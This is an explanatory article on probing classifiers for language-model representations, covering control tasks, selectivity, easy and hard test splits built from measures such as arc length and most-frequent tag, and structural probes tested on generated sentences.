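# Hard Examples for Probing Classifiers: What Counts as Hard, and How Easy and Hard Test Sets Are Built

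## What a probe measures, and why its average score can mislead

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to find out whether those activations carry some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies that look inside language models for linguistic phenomena and found that 74% used probes.

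Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as a single average over all the words or sentences in a test set. This average can be high even when the probe fails on the informative examples, because a crude rule already gives the right answer on most of the test set. Some researchers therefore sort the test examples into easy and hard ones and compare the probe's accuracy on each group. They use many sorting methods, which can disagree about whether a given example is hard.

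### Training a probe

The researcher keeps the language model frozen, meaning its weights never change. The researcher runs a set of sentences through the model and saves the activations at one chosen layer. The vector for each word is that word's representation at that layer. BERT, an early transformer model from Google that much of this literature relies on, has twelve layers in its base version, plus a layer 0. Layer 0 holds static embeddings, which are the word vectors before the model has mixed in any context.

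Each representation then needs a gold label, the answer that the dataset records for it. The labels usually come from a corpus that linguists have annotated. The researcher fits a classifier to the pairs of vectors and labels. The simplest one is linear. For a representation *h* it computes

softmax(A*h* + b)

where the matrix A has one row per label, b is a vector of offsets, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The other common choice has one hidden layer (leaving out the offsets):

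softmax(W₂ g(W₁*h*))

Here g replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine features of *h* in ways that no weighted sum can. The researcher then runs the fitted probe on sentences that were not used in training and computes the share of correct predictions. Many studies repeat this for each layer to find which one gives the highest score.

### Two tasks on one sentence

In part-of-speech tagging, the probe receives one word's representation and has to name the word's grammatical class. In dependency labelling it receives two representations, one for a word and one for its head (the word on which it grammatically depends), and has to name the relation between them. Here are both sets of labels for the sentence *They book the early flight*:

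| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| They | pronoun | book | subject |
| book | verb | none | root of the sentence |
| the | determiner | flight | determiner |
| early | adjective | flight | adjectival modifier |
| flight | noun | book | object |

A tagging probe should output "verb" for the vector of *book*, and a dependency probe should output "object" for the vectors of *flight* and *book*. Real label sets are longer. The Penn Treebank, best known for its Wall Street Journal articles, distinguishes 45 tags. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses 16 tags and 30 relations from the English Web Treebank, a corpus of online text. That corpus has 35 relations, but the paper drops any with fewer than 100 training tokens or 10 test tokens. Its average therefore excludes the rarest relations, which probably include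 some of the harder ones.

Four of the five words in the example have their most common English tag. The exception is *book*, which is usually a noun. A lookup table that stores each word's most common tag and ignores the rest of the sentence would therefore score 80% here. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) built such a table from the newspaper text of the Penn Treebank, and it scored 89.9%. Their best probe, on a trained language model, scored 97.0%, about seven points higher. The problem remains with newer models. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that word identity and grammatical category correlate so strongly that a probe may get the category right as a by-product of identifying the word.

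### Reading out the property, or learning the task

Between 2018 and 2020, this worry grew into a dispute, across several papers, about what probes measure. A high score could mean that the representation encodes grammar, or that the probe learned grammar from the labelled examples.

Zhang and Bowman compared recurrent networks trained on tasks such as word prediction and translation with a random encoder, a model of the same architecture with untrained weights. Although the random encoder had learned nothing about English, a probe on it tagged 93.8% of words correctly, about three points behind the best trained model. On a finer tagging task with 1,327 labels, the probe on the random encoder trailed the best trained model by about eight points.

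Their explanation was that a network with random weights still blends each word's neighbours into its vector, and that a probe with plenty of training data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Two further experiments supported this. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the probe on the random encoder fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% of a lookup table built from the same data, while the probe on the best of the trained encoders still scored 94.8%. Probes trained to identify a neighbouring word did better on the random encoders than on any trained one. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained encoders' lead in tagging came from syntactic features, since it could not come from better information about neighbouring words.

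These figures also show how much an average can hide. If both probes get every word right that the lookup table gets right, they can differ only on the remaining 10.1% of words. The trained model's probe then gets 70% of those words right (7.1 of the 10.1 points), and the random encoder's probe gets 39% (3.9 points). A gap of three points on the full test set becomes a gap of more than thirty on the words where context matters. The assumption is surely not exactly true, but the rough size of that gap is the reason for having a hard set.

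In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they devised control tasks, which give every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays fixed across the corpus. *Book*, for example, might be tagged as a determiner wherever it occurs. A language model can't have learned these tags from text, so the probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

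The experiment used the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent model that preceded BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer therefore added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, which a probe has to memorise. On a second task, finding each word's head, the probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

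Selectivity can also change conclusions about which layer best encodes a property. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tags more accurately than one on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the probe on the second layer is more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that accuracy is higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to extract there, so its lead would reflect vocabulary rather than grammar. Something similar may hold for current models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe recovers the input token very well from the earliest layers and worst from the middle ones.

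A control task, though, rules out only shortcuts that use the word itself. In the *book* example, a probe that could recover the previous word, *They*, and the next word, *the*, would need almost nothing else to predict "verb". Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested whether BERT's vectors contain this information by training probes to predict a word's neighbours from its vector alone, out of a vocabulary of 8,282 words. The probes predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2, compared with no more than about 12% from the static embeddings at layer 0. Words three positions away were still recoverable 14.7% of the time.

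This led Kunz and Kuhlmann to propose the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of the surrounding words. They argued that anyone claiming to have found linguistic structure has to rule this out, and that no existing baseline does. Zhang and Bowman's neighbour experiment looks like a counterexample, since their trained models recorded neighbouring words less exactly than random models did but supported better tagging. But exact identity is a strict test. A trained model may keep less specific information about a neighbour, such as that it is a determiner or a form of the verb *go*, which is more useful for tagging than the exact word and which the random encoder doesn't provide. The two sides agree on the numbers but differ over whether this kind of information about the context already counts as grammar.

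Training a probe on less data does not reliably show what a model encodes either. Kunz and Kuhlmann reasoned that if BERT encodes grammatical relations, its middle layers should score best when the probe has little training data. But on dependency labels, with 1,024 training examples or fewer, static embeddings scored higher than layer 6. This is apparently because the probe first learns trivial cues such as the word *the*, which are clearest before the model mixes in context.

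Control tasks have also drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that in a control task *love* is always a noun or always a verb, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This makes the task a poor stand-in for anything in natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a random encoder and found that accuracy dropped substantially. If the probe alone were responsible for that accuracy, changing the encoder should have made no difference. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard decoder-only models (the family that includes the GPT models) two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors. For those models, this proves the condition that Hewitt and Liang introduced with "as long as", at least in theory. It is still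 unknown whether a probe of ordinary size could exploit these differences, which may be minute.

The checks from those years are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the way to interpret a probe's accuracy. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports control accuracies well below the real ones on all five of its tasks, for both BERT and a small Llama model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated the random-encoder comparison for tagging, using BERT and 100 randomly reinitialised copies of it. Only BERT's middle layers did statistically better than the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already present in the word embeddings and is preserved by random layers. It adds that a useful contrast would be a task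 whose answer a linear probe cannot get from the words alone.

### Easy sets, hard sets and three setups

Tagging contains such a task already, in the one word out of ten that defeats the lookup table. What a researcher needs is a rule for picking those words out, or for picking out whatever other examples seem likely to expose a shortcut. (A shortcut is a cue that predicts the gold label on most examples without being the property under test.)

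The general recipe, which Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, set out, starts with a hardness score. This is a function *m* that assigns a number to every example *e*, by a stated rule. If *m(e)* is greater than *m(e′)*, then *e* is the harder of the two. The researcher picks two thresholds, *m₁* and *m₂*, with *m₁* no greater than *m₂*, and defines

easy set = all examples with *m(e)* < *m₁*

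hard set = all examples with *m(e)* > *m₂*

For example, if *m(e)* is the number of words in the sentence and the thresholds are 15 and 30, a word from a 10-word sentence is an easy example, a word from a 40-word sentence is a hard one, and a word from a 20-word sentence belongs to neither set. Moving the thresholds further apart sharpens the contrast between the two sets but leaves fewer examples in each. The rule applies separately to the training data and the test data, so no sentence is used in both.

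With these sets in hand a researcher can run the same probe in three setups. The accuracies below are invented.

| Setup | Training examples | Test examples | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | full range | full range | 95% | 95% |
| Control | full range | hard set | 80% | 64% |
| Extrapolation | easy set | hard set | 62% | 62% |

(The control setup has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks; the names merely collide.)

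Both probes lose 33 points between the standard setup and the extrapolation setup. The control setup splits that loss in two:

standard − extrapolation = (standard − control) + (control − extrapolation)

The first bracket measures how much harder the hard set is, because only the test set changes. The second measures how much lower the probe scores when it is trained without hard examples, because only the training data changes. The split is 15 + 18 for probe A and 31 + 2 for probe B.

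Probe A classifies four in five hard examples correctly once its training data include some, so the representation contains information the probe can use. When trained only on easy examples, it learns a rule that works on those but fails on the hard set. A shortcut would produce this pattern. Probe B does almost as badly on the hard set even when its training data include hard examples. The set is hard for that probe on that representation with either kind of training, so the experiment gives almost no evidence about whether the probe can extrapolate. Reporting only the 95% and the 62% would make the two probes look identical.

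The easy set is smaller than the full training set, so part of the second bracket may be due to having less data rather than to the data being easier. To check, the researcher can train on a random subset the same size as the easy set and measure how much accuracy drops from the smaller size alone.

The recipe does not specify what *m* should be, and "hard" always means hard for someone or something. An example may be hard for a baseline such as the lookup table, for the probe, for the language model itself when it has to answer a question, for a human reader, or for the annotator who chose the gold label, perhaps wrongly. The same word can be hard for one of these and easy for another. For example, the lookup table mislabels *book* in *They book the early flight*, but English readers understand it easily.

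## Six measures of hardness compared on one treebank

When Kunz and Kuhlmann introduced the general recipe in 2021, they tried six versions of the hardness score *m* with the same model, the same kind of probe and the same pool of sentences. The probe's accuracy barely drops on the hard examples selected by one measure, but roughly halves on those selected by another.

They expected extrapolation to be informative because neural networks tend to do well on test data that resemble their training data and badly on data that don't. They cite RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, which could compare people's ages only within a restricted range. They reasoned that a probe that has found an abstract grammatical feature in the vectors should keep working when the examples get harder, so the better a probe extrapolates, the stronger the evidence that it uses such a feature.

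### Model, probe and data

Kunz and Kuhlmann probed all 13 layers, including layer 0, of the base version of BERT, an English model from 2018. BERT splits many less common words into pieces, and for those words they used the vector of the last piece. All the figures below describe this one model, and the six measures might rank differently on a newer or larger one.

Their probe has one hidden layer of 64 units and makes five passes over its training data. They trained it with ten random seeds, took the best accuracy from the five passes for each seed, and averaged the ten results. The paper mentions no separate data for choosing the best pass, so they apparently chose it using the test examples. That inflates every setup's accuracy a little, and it may inflate extrapolation accuracy the most, since accuracy on hard examples can start to fall while the probe is still fitting the easy ones.

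The examples come from 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences of the English Web Treebank. Preliminary runs on the full corpus, which is much larger, showed the same trends. The two tasks are part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In the standard setup, tagging accuracy usually passes 95% and peaks in the lower middle or middle layers, while labelling accuracy can pass 90% and peaks in somewhat higher layers.

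### Six ways to score an example

The table applies each score to the sentence *They book the early flight*. The tag counts, probabilities and numbers of correct answers in the last column are invented.

| Measure | Task | Hardness score *m(e)* | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | both | number of words in the sentence | 5 for every word |
| Arc length | labelling | absolute value of *j* − *k*, the positions of the word and its head | *flight* (5) and *book* (2): 3 |
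| Tag proportions | tagging | 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of the word's training occurrences that carry its gold tag | *book* is a noun 6 times and a verb twice: 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 |
| Most frequent tag | tagging | 0 if the gold tag is the word's most common tag in training, otherwise 1 | *book* as a verb: 1 |
| Sample-specific loss | both | −ln *p*, averaged over ten probes, where *p* is the probability a probe gives the gold label | *p* = 0.5 for five probes and 0.1 for the other five: 1.50 |
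| Speed of learning | both | 1/(*c* + 1), where *c* counts correct answers early in training | *c* = 19: 0.05 |

An arc links a word to its head, and arc length is the distance between the two, so an arc between adjacent words has length 1. Sentence length and arc length depend only on the sentence and its annotation. Outside probing, writing guides use sentence length to judge readability, although Kunz and Kuhlmann note that it correlates only weakly with how complex a sentence is to process. Researchers have long used arc length to evaluate parsers (programs that find the grammatical structure of sentences).

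The two tag scores compare a word's gold tag with the tags that word has in the training sentences. The word *that* shows how they differ. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, which cover a later release than the one Kunz and Kuhlmann used, list it 1,166 times as a subordinating conjunction (*I know that it works*), 1,112 times as a pronoun, 297 times as a determiner (*that flight*) and 18 times as an adverb. With these counts, the tag-proportions score is 0.55 for the conjunction, 0.57 for the pronoun, 0.89 for the determiner and 0.99 for the adverb. The most-frequent-tag score is 0 for the conjunction and 1 for the other three, so a difference of 54 occurrences out of 2,593 puts the pronoun among the hard examples and the conjunction among the easy ones.

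The last two measures, loss and speed of learning, come from curriculum learning, which studies how to present training examples to a model in order of difficulty. Kunz and Kuhlmann first trained ten probes, identical to the real one except for their random seeds, on all the training examples. An example has a high loss if these probes, once trained, give its gold label a low probability. To measure speed of learning, they stopped each probe at seven points early in training, after 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 updates, and counted how many times out of 70 the probes labelled the example correctly. Scores range from 1/71, for an example that all ten probes label correctly at every checkpoint, to 1, for an example that none ever labels correctly.

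### Where the thresholds fall

Kunz and Kuhlmann took their sentence-length thresholds from a readability scale that Flesch and Gould published in 1949. The easy set contains words from sentences of fewer than 17 words, which the scale rates "fairly easy" or easier and 88% of the adults in the original study understood. The hard set contains words from sentences of more than 29 words, which the scale rates "very difficult" and 4.5% of those adults understood.

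The other measures have no comparable scale, so for them *m₁* is the median score and *m₂* is the 75th percentile. Because these cutoffs depend only on the order of the examples, any other function that falls as *c* rises could replace 1/(*c* + 1) in the speed score without changing the sets. The most-frequent-tag score needs no percentile because it takes only two values.

The median arc length is 2 and the 75th percentile is 4. Easy arcs must be shorter than 2, so they all link adjacent words, and hard arcs have a length of 5 or more. In *They book the early flight*, the arcs from *They* to *book* and from *early* to *flight* would be easy. The arcs from *the* to *flight* (length 2) and from *flight* to *book* (length 3) would be in neither set.

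These cuts also shrink the training data. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes on a random half of the standard training set, accuracy fell by at most 1%. A random half is the right size to compare with a split at the median, but it is too large for the readability split. Words from sentences under 17 words must make up less than half of the examples, because the median was 23 words when Kunz and Kuhlmann also tried percentiles for sentence length.

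### Long sentences are barely harder

Sentence length hardly matters for tagging. The probe trained on short sentences mostly scores 1 or 2 points below the control on long ones, and never more than 3. Much of that gap could come from the smaller training set. The gap between the standard and extrapolation setups is larger for dependency labelling, up to 8 points at layer 10, but this is still the smallest loss for any measure on that task.

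Long sentences contain many easy words. If *They book the early flight* opened a 40-word sentence, *the* would still be a determiner with the same neighbours. Labelling depends on a wider context, and Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that sentence length is a more useful measure for tasks that need more context.

The readability thresholds produced a larger loss than the percentiles, which set the cutoffs at 23 and 34 words. The hard sentences in the percentile version are longer, so the larger loss must come from the training data rather than from harder test examples. The cause is either that sentences under 17 words prepare a probe less well for long ones, or that there are fewer of them to train on.

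### Long arcs and uncommon tags

Arc length gives a very different picture. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained the probe on adjacent words only, its accuracy on arcs of length 5 or more did not exceed 46% at any layer. The control, which had seen arcs of every length, reached up to 85% on the same test arcs. Compared with the 90% or so that a probe can reach in the standard setup, long arcs as such cost perhaps 5 points, and the restriction to adjacent training pairs costs another 39. (These are differences between the best layers, which need not be the same layer in each setup.)

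They then raised *m₁* from 2 to 3, so that the easy set also included arcs of length 2, which have one intervening word. Extrapolation accuracy rose by 16 points to at most 62%, still 23 points below the control. Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that under this measure they had no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge from BERT's vectors, although studies with ordinary test sets had reported such evidence. They conceded that a failure to extrapolate does not prove that the knowledge is absent.

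The most-frequent-tag measure also produces large losses. Compared with the standard setup, the control loses 11 to 35 points, depending on the layer, and the extrapolating probe loses 23 to 42. If both have their smallest and largest losses at the same layers, the test words account for 35 of the 42 points lost at the worst layer, and the restricted training data accounts for the other 7. At the best layer, the test words would account for 11 points and the training data for 12.

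Accuracy on these words is very low in the first layers and much higher in later ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann took this to mean that the probe relies heavily on the word itself in the early layers and uses more general information in later ones. The design supports this interpretation, because every word in the easy set carries its usual tag, and a probe can fit the training data perfectly by memorising one tag per word. Those memorised tags are wrong for every word in the hard set that occurred in training. At layer 0, where *book* has the same vector as a noun and as a verb, a probe can do little except predict the memorised tag.

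Kunz's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2024), grew out of this work and describes a 2022 follow-up that measured how much each layer adds to the score of the layer below. The biggest gains for the less frequent tags came in the very first layers, earlier than for the most frequent tags. Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected the opposite, since an unusual tag should need more context. The finding is compatible with the 2021 result. A static embedding helps little with a word in an unusual role, so the first layers that mix in information from neighbouring words add the most.

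Tag proportions are a milder version of the same test. About half of the words in the hard set carry their most common tag. For example, *that* has a score of 0.55 when it is a conjunction, which is its most common tag. The control's accuracy rises only modestly on this easier set. The gap between control and extrapolation shrinks more clearly, presumably because the added easy words greatly raise the extrapolation accuracy, which was very low before.

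### Measures based on the probe's own behaviour

Speed of learning produces the widest gap between control and extrapolation accuracy of any measure. The control scores about as well on the "hard" set as the standard probe does on all examples, and for dependency labelling it scores slightly better at every layer except layer 0. These examples are therefore not hard for a probe that has trained on others like them. But a probe that trains only on the easy set does very badly on them, and its accuracy keeps falling towards the higher layers, whereas probes for syntax typically score best in the middle layers.

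Kunz and Kuhlmann argued that the easy set contains only patterns that a probe learns almost immediately, so the probe can succeed without learning any others. If a pattern is missing from the training data altogether, they added, the probe can't be expected to extrapolate to harder cases of it. A pattern may be missing just because it is rare. At 64 examples per update, the last checkpoint comes after 8,192 examples, probably less than one pass through the data, so the probe has little chance to learn a label with few examples by then. The measure seems to pick out rare patterns at least as much as difficult ones.

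The control probe gets its lowest scores on the split by loss, almost entirely because of how the hard set is built. The set consists of the examples on which ten probes did worst. The control has the same architecture and training data as those ten, so it tends to do badly on the same examples.

A little arithmetic shows how closely the result is tied to the definition. Suppose that the standard probe has accuracy *a*, that the hard set is the quarter of the test examples with the highest loss, and that all the errors fall into that quarter. The accuracy on the hard set is then

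1 − (1 − *a*)/0.25 = 4*a* − 3

If the control's standard accuracy is 95%, the formula gives 80% on the hard set. At 90% it gives 60%, and at 75% it gives zero, because the hard set then contains only errors. The actual sets won't follow the formula exactly, since a correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one and the control probe won't repeat every error of the other ten. Still, a researcher who knows *a* could predict most of the control result without running the experiment. Kunz and Kuhlmann called their own procedure circular. They averaged the loss over ten probes to make the score less dependent on any one of them, but ten probes that differ only in their random seeds probably share most of their weaknesses.

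The extrapolation results for this split are also hard to interpret. For tagging, they are generally close to the control, except in layers 6 to 8, where accuracy collapses even though the other setups do best on those layers. For dependency labelling, the gap is wider throughout. Scores may also not be comparable across layers, because each example in this experiment includes the vector from a particular layer. The ten probes therefore presumably gave each layer its own losses and its own hard set, so a curve across the layers would compare scores on different test examples.

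### The case for arc length and most frequent tag

Kunz and Kuhlmann recommended arc length for pairs of words and the most-frequent-tag measure for single words. Both measures separate the setups clearly and make it easy to see why an example counts as hard. If a probe fails on the arc between *flight* and a verb six words away, the researcher knows that the arc was unusually long. A high loss doesn't show why an example is hard, and two examples with the same loss may have nothing else in common.

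The two measures also apply to other tasks. The most-frequent-tag rule works for any task that gives each word one of a limited number of labels, such as word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word applies). Arc length works for any task on pairs of words, such as deciding whether two expressions refer to the same person.

Kunz wrote in her thesis that the clearest gaps appear for the criteria that allow the best-motivated splitting points, which she took to suggest that arbitrary splitting points do not define a true extrapolation test. This is fair for most frequent tag, which has only one place to split, but it fits arc length less well. "Adjacent or not" is a meaningful linguistic boundary, but the experiment took it from the median of one corpus, and moving it by a single word changed the result by 16 points. The 46% figure therefore depends on the choice of thresholds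 as much as on BERT.

### Labels that adjacent words rarely carry

Another problem with training on adjacent words is that some grammatical relations almost never hold between them. In *tea and coffee*, the treebank links *coffee* to *tea* with the label "conjunct", but *and* separates the two words. A comma in place of *and* would also separate them, because it counts as a word. A probe trained only on arcs of length 1 may therefore have almost no conjuncts to learn from, and a probe has no basis for predicting a label that is missing from its training data, whatever the vectors contain.

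Kunz and Kuhlmann report a single accuracy for all labels, and there seems to be no published count of labels by arc length for their sample. Universal Dependencies' pages for conjuncts, relative clauses, passive subjects, coordinating words, subjects and determiners list the average lengths of these relations in the later release of the corpus. The lengths in the third column follow from the short examples.

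| Relation | Short example (dependent in italics) | Length in the example | Arcs in the corpus | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | *the* flight | 1 | 19,441 | 1.64 |
| Subject | *They* book | 1 | 19,889 | 2.53 |
| Coordinating word | tea *and* coffee | 1 | 8,292 | 2.57 |
| Passive subject | the *table* is set | 2 | 1,448 | 3.81 |
| Relative clause | flights that *land* | 2 | 2,341 | 4.18 |
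| Conjunct | tea and *coffee* | 2 | 9,349 | 6.88 |

(The coordinating word attaches to the conjunct after it, hence its length of 1.)

For the last three relations, English grammar nearly always puts something between the two words. A passive subject normally has an auxiliary such as *is* before its verb. A relative clause normally starts with a pronoun or with its own subject. Informal web text will contain a few exceptions, but too few to provide much training data in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Other labels are scarce at any distance. According to Universal Dependencies, the whole corpus has only 336 clausal subjects (as in *what he said matters*), with an average length of 5.4.

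If the probe never predicts conjuncts, relative clauses or passive subjects, that could explain something like 10 to 20 points of the 39-point drop, slightly less if the control also gets some of them wrong. These three labels together make up about 5% of all arcs, and the hard set holds at most a quarter of all arcs. If half of the arcs with these labels have length 5 or more, they fill roughly a tenth of a hard set of that size, and if all of them do, roughly a fifth. This is a rough estimate from averages, and it assumes the study kept relative clauses and passive subjects as separate labels. Conjuncts, the largest of the three groups, are a basic label in the scheme and do not depend on that choice.

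The result with the softer threshold is consistent with this explanation. Examples like *tea and coffee*, *the table is set* and *flights that land* enter the training data with arcs of length 2, and adding those arcs raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. But this also made the training set larger and closer in length to the test arcs, so the 16-point gain doesn't confirm the explanation.

Even labels that occur in both sets occur in very different proportions. An average length of 1.64 means that at least 36% of determiners are directly next to their noun and at most 16% are five or more words away. A probe trained on adjacent pairs learns to predict determiners often and conjuncts hardly ever. Both tendencies are wrong for long arcs, and a probe that keeps them will lose accuracy there even if the vectors encode grammatical relations perfectly well.

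Some long arcs, however, are very easy to label. In the Universal Dependencies sample sentence *In other words the table is set*, the final full stop attaches to the verb *set*. In a long sentence, the main verb may be twenty words away from the full stop, which puts the arc in the hard set. The probe can still answer "punctuation" just by recognising the full stop. Unless Kunz and Kuhlmann removed punctuation, which they do not mention, part of the 46% probably comes from examples like this.

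Their criticism of speed of learning, that a probe can't extrapolate to patterns it wasn't trained on, therefore also applies to arc length, the measure they prefer. But with arc length, a researcher can look for the missing patterns and correct for them. One remedy would be to drop from the hard set every label with fewer than, say, 50 examples in the easy set. A better one would be to change the control so that its training arcs come from all lengths, with the same number of examples per label as in the easy set. Any remaining gap would then come from distance. Long subjects would be a good place to start, because the subject label is common at both short and long range.

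### Words that never occur in training

The tag measures mostly avoid the problem of missing labels. Removing *book* as a verb from the training data does not remove the verb tag, since *go* and many other words still have it. Their weakness is how they handle unknown words.

Under tag proportions, Kunz and Kuhlmann gave every word that does not occur in the training sentences the maximum score of 1. If *flights* never occurs there, it counts as harder than *that* used as a determiner (0.89), although hardly any reader would hesitate over *flights*. The word also occurred many times in BERT's own training data, so BERT probably gives it a vector much like those of other plural nouns. The score puts rare words and ambiguous words into one hard set, though they are difficult for different reasons. For a rare word, the probe has to generalise from other words, and for an ambiguous word, it has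 to use the context to override what it learned about the word.

They state this rule only for tag proportions, but the formula for most frequent tag has the same effect. A word with no tag in the training data has no most frequent tag for its gold tag to match, so it scores 1. The results suggest that unknown words did end up in that hard set. At layer 0, a probe trained on the easy set should get almost every known word in the hard set wrong, for the reasons above. Yet its accuracy is at most 42 points below that of the standard setup at any layer. Tagging without context is usually quite accurate. If the standard setup reached 80% at layer 0, the probe trained on the easy set still scored at least 38% on the hard set. Those correct answers probably came largely from unknown words whose tags are easy to guess from their embeddings.

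With only 1,000 training sentences, such words are bound to be common in the test data. They may make the early layers look better at using context than they are. A stricter version of the test would leave out unknown words or report them separately. It might also leave out near-ties such as *that*, whose second most common tag is almost as common as the first.

With those changes to the most-frequent-tag measure, memorised tags would score zero on the hard set, so every correct answer apart from a few lucky errors would have to come from the context. The measure would still not show how the probe uses that context. A probe could learn from easy examples that a word between *They* and *the* is usually a verb, and so tag *book* correctly in *They book the early flight*. It would need only the identities of the two neighbouring words, which Kunz and Kuhlmann found in 2020 could be recovered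 from BERT's vectors more than half of the time.

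## Sentences made hard by distance, depth and competing nouns

A word's immediate neighbours help little when the answer depends on a word further away. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the noun next to *moves* is *cat*, but the subject is *mouse*. Researchers use three quantities to describe this kind of structural difficulty.

Linear distance, also called arc length, is 4 between *mouse* and *moves* in the first sentence. Syntactic depth is the number of links between a word and the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. In *The cat believes that the mouse moves*, *believes* has depth 0, *moves* has depth 1 and *mouse* has depth 2. An attractor is a noun that competes with the true subject for a link to the verb, as *cat* does in the first sentence.

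In ordinary text, distance, depth and the number of competing nouns tend to rise together, because the words between a subject and its verb often include another noun or a whole clause. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, therefore generated sentences that vary these factors separately. They tested structural probes, which have to find the syntactic links between words instead of labelling them.

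### From distances to a tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It relies on tree distance, the number of links on the path between two words in the sentence's syntax tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the paper, gives the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. The adjacent words *store* and *was* have a tree distance of 4, while *chef* and *was* are six positions apart but have a tree distance of 1. The tree distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, apart from the direction of its links. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) adds that the rank order of the distances is enough.

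The probe is a single matrix B, which maps each word's representation *h* into a smaller space:

predicted distance between words *i* and *j* = ‖B(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖²

B is trained to minimise the absolute difference between this number and the true tree distance, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence and then over sentences. Training does not use the names of the grammatical relations. Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, and took this as evidence that the models' vectors encode whole syntax trees.

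To turn predicted distances into a tree, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words without forming a loop and has the smallest total distance. One way is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. In an invented example, the probe predicts 1.0 for *mouse* and *cat*, 1.1 for *cat* and *moves*, and 1.2 for *mouse* and *moves*, where the true distances are 1, 2 and 1. The procedure links *mouse* to *cat* and *cat* to *moves*, then skips the link between *mouse* and *moves*. The verb is therefore linked to *cat* instead of its subject, *mouse*, because of a difference of 0.1. Every wrong link displaces a right one, because a tree over *t* words always has *t* − 1 links.

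### Constructions that separate the factors

Diego-Simón and colleagues probed layer 16 of three models. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 that have 32 layers and process text from left to right. BERT-large has 340 million parameters and 24 layers and processes text in both directions. Besides the structural probe, they used the Polar Probe, which largely the same group had introduced in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). The Polar Probe is also trained to make links of the same type point in the same direction, so the angle of a link indicates its type and which of the two words is the head.

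Both probes were trained on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank and tested on 1,869 other sentences from that corpus, plus 80,000 generated ones. This is the control setup because the training sentences were ordinary ones of every distance and depth, although most links in the treebank join adjacent words.

The generated sentences share a vocabulary and contain one, two or three nestings, which are phrases or clauses placed inside or after one another. The table shows the paper's examples with two nestings, plus a sentence with adverbs as fillers. Distance is measured in words and depth in links, with the main verb at depth 0.

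| Construction | Sentence | Subject and verb | Linear distance | Depth of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb fillers | The mouse quickly and silently moves | mouse, moves | 4 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | mouse, moves | 7 | 0 |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | cat, believes | 1 | 0 |
| | | fox, expects | 1 | 1 |
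| | | mouse, moves | 1 | 2 |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | mouse, moves | 9 | 0 |
| | | cat, chases | 5 | 2 |
| | | fox, protects | 1 | 4 |

Fillers lengthen the distance between subject and verb without adding a noun. A prepositional phrase also lengthens it but adds an attractor, while the verb stays at the root. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, which has a single phrase, the distance is 4, the same as with the two adverbs, so the two sentences are nearly the same length but only this one has a competing noun. Right branching keeps the distance at 1 and varies the depth. In centre embedding, the distance shrinks as the depth grows, from the shallowest verb, which is furthest from its subject, to the deepest, which is right next to its subject.

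These constructions isolate depth less well than distance or competing nouns. The fillers separate distance from competing nouns, but every added level of nesting also adds a noun.

### Distance outweighs depth

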